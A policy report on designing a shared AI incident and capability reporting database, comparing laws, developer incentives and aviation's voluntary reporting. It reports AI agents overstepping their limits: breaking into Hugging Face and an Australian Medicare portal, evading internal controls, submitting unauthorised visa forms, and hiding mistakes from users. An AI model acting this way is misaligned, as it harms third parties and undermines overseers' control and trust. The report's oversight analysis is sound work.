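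For the safeguards field, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around the rules on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model itself, though OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the name in the entry would need updating, though the identifier stayed the same. OpenAI had reported that Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems in a test informed by the Hugging Face break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to expand its warning that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

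A change like this can matter as much as a new score. Someone who read only the earlier text might put too much weight on the zero. The database should therefore keep every version of an entry, with dates, and notify previous readers when its meaning has changed.

On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target depends on. It would make sense to record this as a separate risk and link it to the first entry, because the institute's finding is about what Astra does without permission, whereas OpenAI's designation was about what it can do.

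The finding does not change the Critical designation, but it complicates OpenAI's 1 September statement that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Both results could be accurate, because the company and the institute ran different tests. The operator should list the results side by side, with the version, instructions and active safeguards for each, and should not combine them into one rating.

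A model registry would not have recorded much of this. Under McKernon and colleagues' rules, OpenAI would have had to register Astra before its release in September, but not to report its suspicion on 7 August. After that, the next routine check might have come months later. The rules would require a full new registration if a later version was, for example, 20% larger or 20% better on a test of some dangerous ability, but the institute's finding did not depend on a new version. Only developers file reports, so the institute would have had to publish its result somewhere else.

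### Who could read what

McKernon and colleagues would let only approved government officials read their registry. The public could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. The shared database could be more open if it divided each entry into levels.

The public level of an entry would name the system and its developer, describe the capability in general terms, and give the date, the level of confidence and the main test conditions. OpenAI has already published most of this for Astra. McKernon and colleagues describe a similar division in the EU's chemicals register, which makes a substance's classification and labelling public but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential.

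Participating governments would also see the detailed results, the number of runs, the tools the model had and the known weaknesses of its safeguards. They need these details to decide whether to run their own tests or to warn hospitals and power companies. Their officials could read them as soon as the developer filed the entry.

Named defenders, the organisations that can fix or protect whatever the capability threatens, would get technical details about their own systems and little else. For example, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during its tests, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, who needed to know the exact flaws but not Astra's other test results.

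Details of unfixed flaws should not go to every participating government either, because some governments' intelligence services would like to use them. The safest arrangement would be for the developer to send the details straight to the software's maintainers and record in the database only that it had sent them.

Companies already restrict access to their models similarly. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features. The operator could use a similar list of vetted organisations to decide who can read a report, but it should not leave the choice entirely to the developer, because a company would naturally think of its large customers first, even when a small country's electricity network might need the warning more.

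Some reporters' names also need protection. The OECD form requires the submitter's role, email address and affiliation, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats anonymity as a separate design decision. The operator could verify an employee's identity and publish only a general description, such as "works for the developer".

### Whether publishing does harm

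McKernon and colleagues warn that test results and lists of alternative uses could help someone misuse a model or get around its safeguards. The more detailed a report is, the more it helps an attacker. Criminals who read that a model can break into well-protected software learn that it is worth stealing. The instructions and tools from the test could save them weeks of work, and they could use a working exploit directly in an attack. Leaving out the method removes most of this danger, and a reader can still understand the risk from a summary of the result.

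Another option is to delay publication. Security specialists generally publicize a flaw if attackers already know about it, and keep it quiet until there is a fix if few people do, according to the OECD blog post. This works because someone can repair the flaw, but there is no such repair to wait for when a model has become good at finding flaws, so a delayed capability report needs a set end date.

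The delay before publication also has to be short. Open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that if the delay were six months, a model with a similar ability might already be free to download when the public heard about the first one. A delay of a few weeks would give defenders time to prepare and still leave the public most of the warning time.

Restricting access creates its own risk, because a database of confidential reports from every leading developer would be an obvious target for hackers. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records, as a reason to leave details such as the location of data centres out of a registry. The shared database could likewise store only a summary of each test and a note of who holds the full logs.

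The other objection is that reports could intensify competition. When a report shows that one company's model has reached some ability, its rivals learn that the goal is achievable, and they may rush towards it and cut back on safety work. McKernon and colleagues raise this danger for registries. It is harder to deal with than the danger from attackers, because leaving out the training method stops rivals from copying it, but they still learn that their own efforts could succeed.

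Restricting access does not solve this problem either. If the United States and China both joined, each could read the other's reports and react in the way the other feared. Delaying publication could preserve a company's lead for a while, but the governments would still read the report on the first day.

The objection is weaker when the company is about to announce the result anyway. Developers advertise what their models can do, and OpenAI published its suspicion about Astra on its own website, so competitors would have learned little more from an entry. An entry would reveal more about a capability that a company meant to keep inside its laboratory for months, but governments also know least about those capabilities. A broad description such as "a large improvement in cyber ability" would give rivals a less precise target than a score on a named test, though officials would also learn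 less from it.

All of these protections make it harder for outsiders to check the claims. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that public registries provide the most transparency and accountability, but say a private registry would be easier to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny. If entries were open only to governments, the AI Security Institute could still have compared its results with OpenAI's because it is a government body, but university researchers, journalists and people in countries that had not joined could not have done so.

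Summaries have a similar drawback, because a researcher who cannot see the method cannot rerun a test or notice that it was badly designed. The operator could let vetted researchers apply for access to the restricted level, but researchers who depend on that permission may hesitate to publish criticism, and they might be unable to show readers the evidence for it.

At least the broad test conditions should always be public: whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and whether customers get the same version. These details are of little use to an attacker, and without them outsiders can't tell how much a claim like "Critical" means.

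## What the law already makes developers report

The law doesn't yet require developers to report most of what they would put in the shared database. As of 4 December 2026, laws in California, the European Union and China required some reports about AI systems, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect at the start of 2027. Nearly all of these reporting requirements are triggered by serious harm, a security failure or illegal activity. Very few are triggered by a test result, and almost none by a new use.

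### The laws compared

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | In force on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
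| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | No |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Major cybersecurity incident | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of hours | Yes |

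SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An event counts if it causes a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also counts if somebody dies or is injured because an outsider gained access to the model's weights or the developer lost control of the model. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

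Developers file these reports with California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois definitions as essentially the same as California's. The shorter deadlines will therefore bring reports in sooner but add few new ones. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and the state's fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

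In the EU, developers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

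Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's deadline for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of the incident, is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's most severe risks around the time of release, and revise it if they have reason to think the assessment no longer holds. This report is the closest thing in any of these laws to a capability report, but the public gets at most a summary of it.

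By contrast, China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a network in China. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a major incident within one hour, and most other operators must tell the provincial internet regulator within four hours. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the duty to report would fall first on the company that ran the servers, not on the agent's developer. Other laws set the penalties, and those who report late or hide an incident face heavier punishment if serious harm follows.

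Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content must remove it, fix the model and tell the authorities. A provider must also report users it catches using the service for illegal activity, the only duty in the table that depends on what users do. These rules also rely on penalties in other laws, and they don't apply to a system a company has not offered to the public in China. Neither set requires the authorities to publish the reports.

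Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly at Chinese institutions, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study did not cover military AI.

### The Hugging Face break-in under two laws

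California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The break-in probably didn't meet the law's definition of a reportable incident because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The deception part of the definition is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's agents did get around its internal controls. But to meet it, the agents would also have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether they did, and a developer deciding whether to report itself has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

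OpenAI did notify the EU, but Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the company had to report the break-in at all, so the notification doesn't show that the European threshold is lower. The break-in caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

The AI Office still judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. So the notification mattered in practice even if the law didn't require it, because it gave European officials an account to examine and criticize. The episode is weak evidence that the duty itself works. Fischer and Presta add that no AI break-out so far has clearly met the definition in the American state laws.

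### The White House's demand

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such break-outs. The closest equivalent is a statement issued on 9 October 2026 by the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had sent visa applications to the State Department. The task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said the process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full.

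The statement cites no statute. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, but Curi and colleagues note that it left penalties and enforcement unclear. The Force's later actions also make it look more like a political demand than a legal duty. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force had formally adopted its charter. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Two days later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory.

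Companies still have good reason to comply, because one of the Force's leaders also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue them. Another leader, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building the reporting system, which Stan describes as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The 120 days end around 12 February 2027.

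At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Reports conflict on whether the task force also wants to shield developers from legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, described 12 months of limited liability to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. CNA's account fits Geller's better because it mentions legal protection for infrastructure providers but not for developers.

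The Force met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists agreed dates for hiring auditors, setting internal controls and convening board committees, but none for reporting incidents.

The federal government's most detailed text on the subject is voluntary. On 16 October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set. They also cover near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

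The definition is far broader than California's because it requires no injury and no outside victim. It excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent read. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies should meet any legal duties they already have, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. It also says they should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

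In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive objects that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and that none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it. More guidance may follow, since NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

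### Three cases

The table compares these rules by showing what each set would probably produce in three hypothetical cases. In the first, a company's testers find that an unreleased model can break into well-protected software. In the second, an agent does something unauthorised that causes little harm, as in the visa case. In the third, a developer discovers, months after release, that small clinics have started using its model to set drug doses, with no known injuries.

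| Rules | Dangerous capability in testing | Unauthorised action, little harm | New use after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Risk report around release, under the code | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| California | Perhaps a confidential summary within months | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report |
| China | Nothing while the model stays internal | Probably nothing from the developer | A report only if the use is illegal |
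| US federal | Voluntary disclosure | The Force expects a report; NIST's practices encourage one | Nothing |

California's law comes closest to requiring a report of the internal test. Besides reporting incidents, the largest developers it covers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. One of these summaries could include the testers' finding, but three months is a long wait, and a summary need not include much detail about the test.

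The European risk report would have more detail, but it is due only around the model's release. If the company never released the model, it might never submit the report.

Federal officials can learn of a capability earlier without any reporting law. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of cyber risks, so officials clearly knew something about what the model could do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime but complains that the government had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. The arrangement also gives officials no obvious way to learn about a model that nobody plans to release.

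The companies' agreement to warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum could cover the testers' result, but it doesn't require them to tell governments. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the details of how the companies implement and use the agreement are unclear.

The visa case shows how much the definition of an incident matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised.

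No state law would require developers to report this case, now or in 2027. The case doesn't obviously fit the European definition either, because the model caused no serious harm and used a form open to the public. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident under the NIST practices. That seems right, though a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant".

A short deadline does not guarantee a prompt report, because deadlines generally run from when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to notice. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until late September.

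It would have helped more in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into government systems in June. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told the government only in mid-September. A 72-hour rule that covered the incident would have required notice in August. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time between an incident and its discovery, which depends on how closely a company watches its own agents.

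Some companies now publish reports of incidents that no law covers. OpenAI announced a framework for this in September and released six reports, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In one case, models used websites to pass information to each other. But OpenAI decides what to include, and it described the six reports as an initial set, not a full account.

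The clinics' use of a chatbot to set doses would lead to almost no reports anywhere. It could be dangerous without being illegal, so the Chinese duty to report illegal use might not apply. The European code takes account of changes in how people use a model only if they affect its most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber attacks. A badly calculated dose in a village clinic is not that kind of risk. Under the American laws, the first report could come only after an injury, and even then the case would probably fall outside their definitions.

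Only the European rules reliably send information to another country's authorities. Most frontier developers are American, so their reports to the AI Office go to a foreign regulator. California may pass its reports to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell Canada or Japan. The American federal arrangements and the Chinese ones send information to their own countries' agencies. Another government could read whatever the company chose to publish, as it could with the visa case, but it would have no right to the rest.

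### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief proposes seven changes to the American and European rules. Two would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these two changes would cover cases that the current rules miss, like the visa case, where an agent does something unauthorised in a test and nobody happens to get hurt.

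Three more of GovAI's recommendations would make it easier to find out what happened in an incident. The first is independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not currently require. The second is more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. A company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know which developer to contact, and the developer may not know that its agent was there. The third is a rule specifying what data developers must keep. Without one, a company could meet its reporting deadline but have already deleted the logs needed to explain the incident.

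The other two concern protection for companies that report and follow-up on their reports. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, because a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. It would also require developers to plan fixes, have someone check that they made them, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The EU has no rule that developers must routinely share such lessons, so one company could repeat a mistake that another made a month earlier.

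These changes are sensible, and the broader trigger is probably the most valuable, because nobody can investigate a problem they don't know about. Some governments are considering similar changes. According to UA.News, Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the OpenAI breach, including one to consider requiring incident reports by set deadlines. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* on 18 November that California had proposed wider safety legislation, including standards and continuing oversight of developers.

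But all seven recommendations concern incidents and near misses, so none would require a report if a model broke into well-protected software during a test that went as planned.

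## Why a developer would report or stay silent

Since the law requires few of these reports, the shared database would depend on developers volunteering information. A developer that does this bears most of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public.

### What a report costs and what it brings

The most obvious risk of reporting is to the developer's reputation. People read that its model did something alarming, but they don't hear what happened at a competitor that kept quiet. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, argue that this discourages every developer from sharing incidents, especially if it can't trust its competitors to share theirs.

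Publicity can also bring investigators. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 American states demanded that evidence be preserved and California's attorney general reportedly began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Lawmakers may also respond with new rules. A capability report is less likely to lead to a lawsuit, since nobody has been hurt, but rivals can learn from it what is achievable.

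The benefits to the company are less certain. A regulator may go easier on a company that admits a problem. Banks and governments may prefer to buy from a developer that is open about its failures. If an agent has found a security flaw in somebody's system, telling the owner lets them fix it before a criminal finds it. A report of an impressive capability can also be good advertising.

A company would also benefit from reading other developers' reports, but if the database is open to all developers, it gets this benefit whether or not it contributes.

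Each developer would rather leave the reporting to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each have one thing to report. Filing leaves a developer 8 units worse off, after counting its own private benefits, and each of the other five gains 3 from reading the report. If all six file, each gains 15 from the others' reports and loses 8 by filing, for a net gain of 7. A developer that stays silent while the other five file gains the full 15. All six therefore have the same incentive to stay silent, and if they all do, nobody gains anything.

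Kolt and colleagues' rule would change this by giving developers access to information only if they contribute. It works only once enough companies take part, though. If two others are reporting, access is worth 6, less than the 8 a company loses by reporting. If three are, access is worth 9 and joining makes sense. A company could also get around the rule by filing one harmless report a year to keep its access while holding back the report that would embarrass it.

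### A condition for reporting

Let C be the cost of reporting, B the private benefit, q the probability that someone discovers the company's silence, and D the cost to the company if they do. Reporting costs C − B overall, while silence has an expected cost of q × D. A company that cares only about these costs will report if

C − B < q × D.

The table works this out for four situations. All the figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

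| Situation | C | B | D | Reporting pays if q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 10 | 2 | 40 | above 20% |
| Safe harbour for companies that report | 4 | 2 | 40 | above 5% |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | 10 | 2 | 160 | above 5% |
| Contributors-only access, three others reporting | 10 | 11 | 40 | anything, even zero |

In the first row, the company saves 8 by staying silent but risks losing 40 if discovered, so it reports only if the chance of discovery is above 8/40, or 20%. The second row adds a safe harbour, a rule that protects prompt reporters from some penalties or lawsuits. This cuts C from 10 to 4, so the company saves only 2 by staying silent and reports if the chance of discovery is above 2/40, or 5%.

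The condition implies that developers would treat incidents and capabilities very differently. An incident often has a victim, who may notice it and complain. If testers inside a laboratory find that a model can do something new, no outsider can notice. In most places, no law punishes the company for staying silent, so both q and D are small. The database would therefore get few reports of capabilities that companies want to keep private, unless the burden of reporting became very small or access to other companies' reports became very valuable.

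In the model, the developer already knows what happened, but a real developer can avoid finding out. If penalties apply only to developers that knew about an incident and hid it, a developer that never reviews its old logs is safer than one that does.

The model also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, but a real company can report late, leave out the worst part, or send the report to someone who won't read it. No one knows q, and it can change quickly once journalists and researchers start looking. Employees who disagree with the company's decision can leak the story, and some managers will report simply because they think it is right. The formula counts harm to outsiders only if it eventually hurts the company, which is the main reason a government might want to change the company's incentives.

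### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

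OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. The email came 84 days after the portal break-in, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* points out. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it.

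OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts was reasonable, but the notice still seems to have contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its public statement on 28 September, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A short warning in August, marked as unconfirmed and corrected later, would have served Australia better.

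The chance of discovery may have looked low. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies had not noticed the break-in before OpenAI told them, and that the government's inquiry would examine why. But outsiders were finding other things OpenAI's agents had done. On 4 September, researchers published an account of roughly 17,000 posts the agents had left on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The email to Australia followed within a week. The timing fits the reporting condition, but it doesn't show that the wiki story prompted the email.

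Australia also lost some time. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent, so the agency, like OpenAI, was worried about publicity.

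Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that a message to a public mailbox was unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the government still set out to examine whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

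Other companies could conclude from this that OpenAI brought a criminal inquiry on itself by reporting something nobody had noticed, or that most of its trouble came from reporting late and badly. The second reading has some support, because the prime minister's complaints to OpenAI's chief executive were largely about the delay and the email. But the criminal inquiry was about the break-in itself, so reporting promptly would have reduced OpenAI's trouble without removing it.

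### The argument over deadlines

Australia's response in November included plans for an AI safety regulator. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks, although the government's review only recommended considering this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the reports would cover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. The same review led the government to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which could encourage companies to take more care but could also make candid reports riskier.

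Singapore also wanted faster notice. On 13 October, its national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI replied two days later, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations immediately once it was confident an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

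Because of the words "once it was confident", OpenAI could keep this promise and still spend four weeks becoming confident, as it did with Australia. Lehane conceded that the company should have been much faster. He also noted, fairly, that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear anything, while others want to know at once. An entry that is first marked "suspected" and then updated as evidence arrives would satisfy both, provided the deadline runs from the first reasonable suspicion.

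Lehane also said OpenAI supported setting such rules through legislation or regulation. The company has asked for mandatory national requirements in the United States too, including clear rules on reporting incidents. Rules that bind every developer can benefit a company like OpenAI. They remove the disadvantage of being the only one to report, and a company that helps write them can influence where the thresholds fall.

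### What voluntary schemes have produced

OpenAI published its own disclosure scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki story broke. According to CNA, OpenAI officials had known about the wiki posts and chosen not to disclose them. The company said the posts were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It had also acknowledged some other episodes, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them.

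OpenAI's framework covers incidents from any stage between development and public use, even if they hurt no one and are not part of a pattern, according to The Standard. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, and that complex cases have no fixed timetable.

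The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into the track for complex cases. The Medicare break-in probably would have too, since that track is meant particularly for cases involving third parties. So the firm targets apply to the reports that are easiest for the company to publish, while reports on the most serious cases can be delayed. Complex cases take longer to investigate, but the company could publish a first notice before it finishes investigating.

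The scheme is still better than staying silent until someone else finds out. The six initial reports included cases of models hiding mistakes from users, which outsiders were unlikely to have traced to a training run. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

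The widest voluntary scheme is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025 at the request of the G7 countries. Companies use a common form to describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Under a second version, companies can report at any time, and the OECD invites reports from companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The OECD's description of the scheme still gives only the first-round total. The OECD will include reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

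These reports describe a company's procedures, not what its models have done. The first question in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is how the company defines and classifies risks. OpenAI answered that its safety framework tracks several categories of risk and requires safeguards for models that score "High" on capability. This is useful background that a reader could compare with another company's answer. But a developer could complete the form fully and honestly without mentioning any particular incident or test result. This probably helps explain why companies take part, since answers like these do them little harm.

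A few companies have also promised to tell a government when a model becomes dangerous. The Future of Life Institute compared these promises in November 2025.

| Company | Promise to notify a government, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a relevant US government body if a model needs more than its second level of protection (ASL-2) |
| Google DeepMind | Will "aim to share relevant information" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
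| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | None found |
| Z.ai | No promise listed, but the company said it had a 24-hour protocol and contacts at government agencies |

Anthropic's promise came closest to a capability report because a test result could trigger it before any incident. But the company promised to notify only the American government, and it did not commit to describing what the model could do. Google DeepMind's promise was looser because the company would decide whether a risk was "unmitigated". If it believed its safeguards were good enough, it had no reason to tell anybody.

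The institute also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers in the table. That has changed for at least OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on responding to critical safety incidents, including reporting them externally.

### What aviation does differently

The best-known voluntary reporting scheme is in American aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's.

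The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because few pilots wanted to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for more details. They then remove names and other identifying facts, return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, and add the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert someone who can fix it.

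Reporters get two protections. The FAA may not use their reports in enforcement cases. If it learns of a violation another way, it can record the violation but won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided they meet certain conditions. They must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not show a lack of competence, and must not involve a crime or an accident. The reporter must not have committed another violation in the previous five years.

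NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, and around 100,000 arrive in a typical year. This volume is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a body they trust. The evidence that the system prevents accidents is weaker. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better warning systems, engines and training. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

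Some of this would transfer well to AI. A body without the power to punish could receive the reports, and a company could get credit for filing before it had finished its investigation. Avin and colleagues similarly suggest that companies disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party.

Anonymity is the hardest part to copy. A report from one of hundreds of thousands of American pilots is hard to trace once NASA has removed the flight number and the date. With six frontier developers, a reader guessing at random has a one-in-six chance of being right, and any useful detail about the model improves the odds. If the operator removed enough detail to hide the company, it would also remove the version and test conditions that make an entry useful.

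Pilots and AI developers also have different motives. A pilot is on board the plane and so has a personal reason to report hazards, and a rival airline gains very little from learning that somebody misread a chart. An AI developer that reports a new capability or use may give away a commercial secret. Developers also have far fewer reports to send, so an analyst can't look for patterns across thousands of similar cases.

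The aviation system therefore offers a better model for individual employees than for companies. The large developers have thousands of staff, and an engineer who saw an agent do something odd could report it to an outside body without the company's permission. That body could then follow up with the developer without naming the engineer. Reporting would still be risky if only three people had seen the test, because the developer could guess who had reported it.

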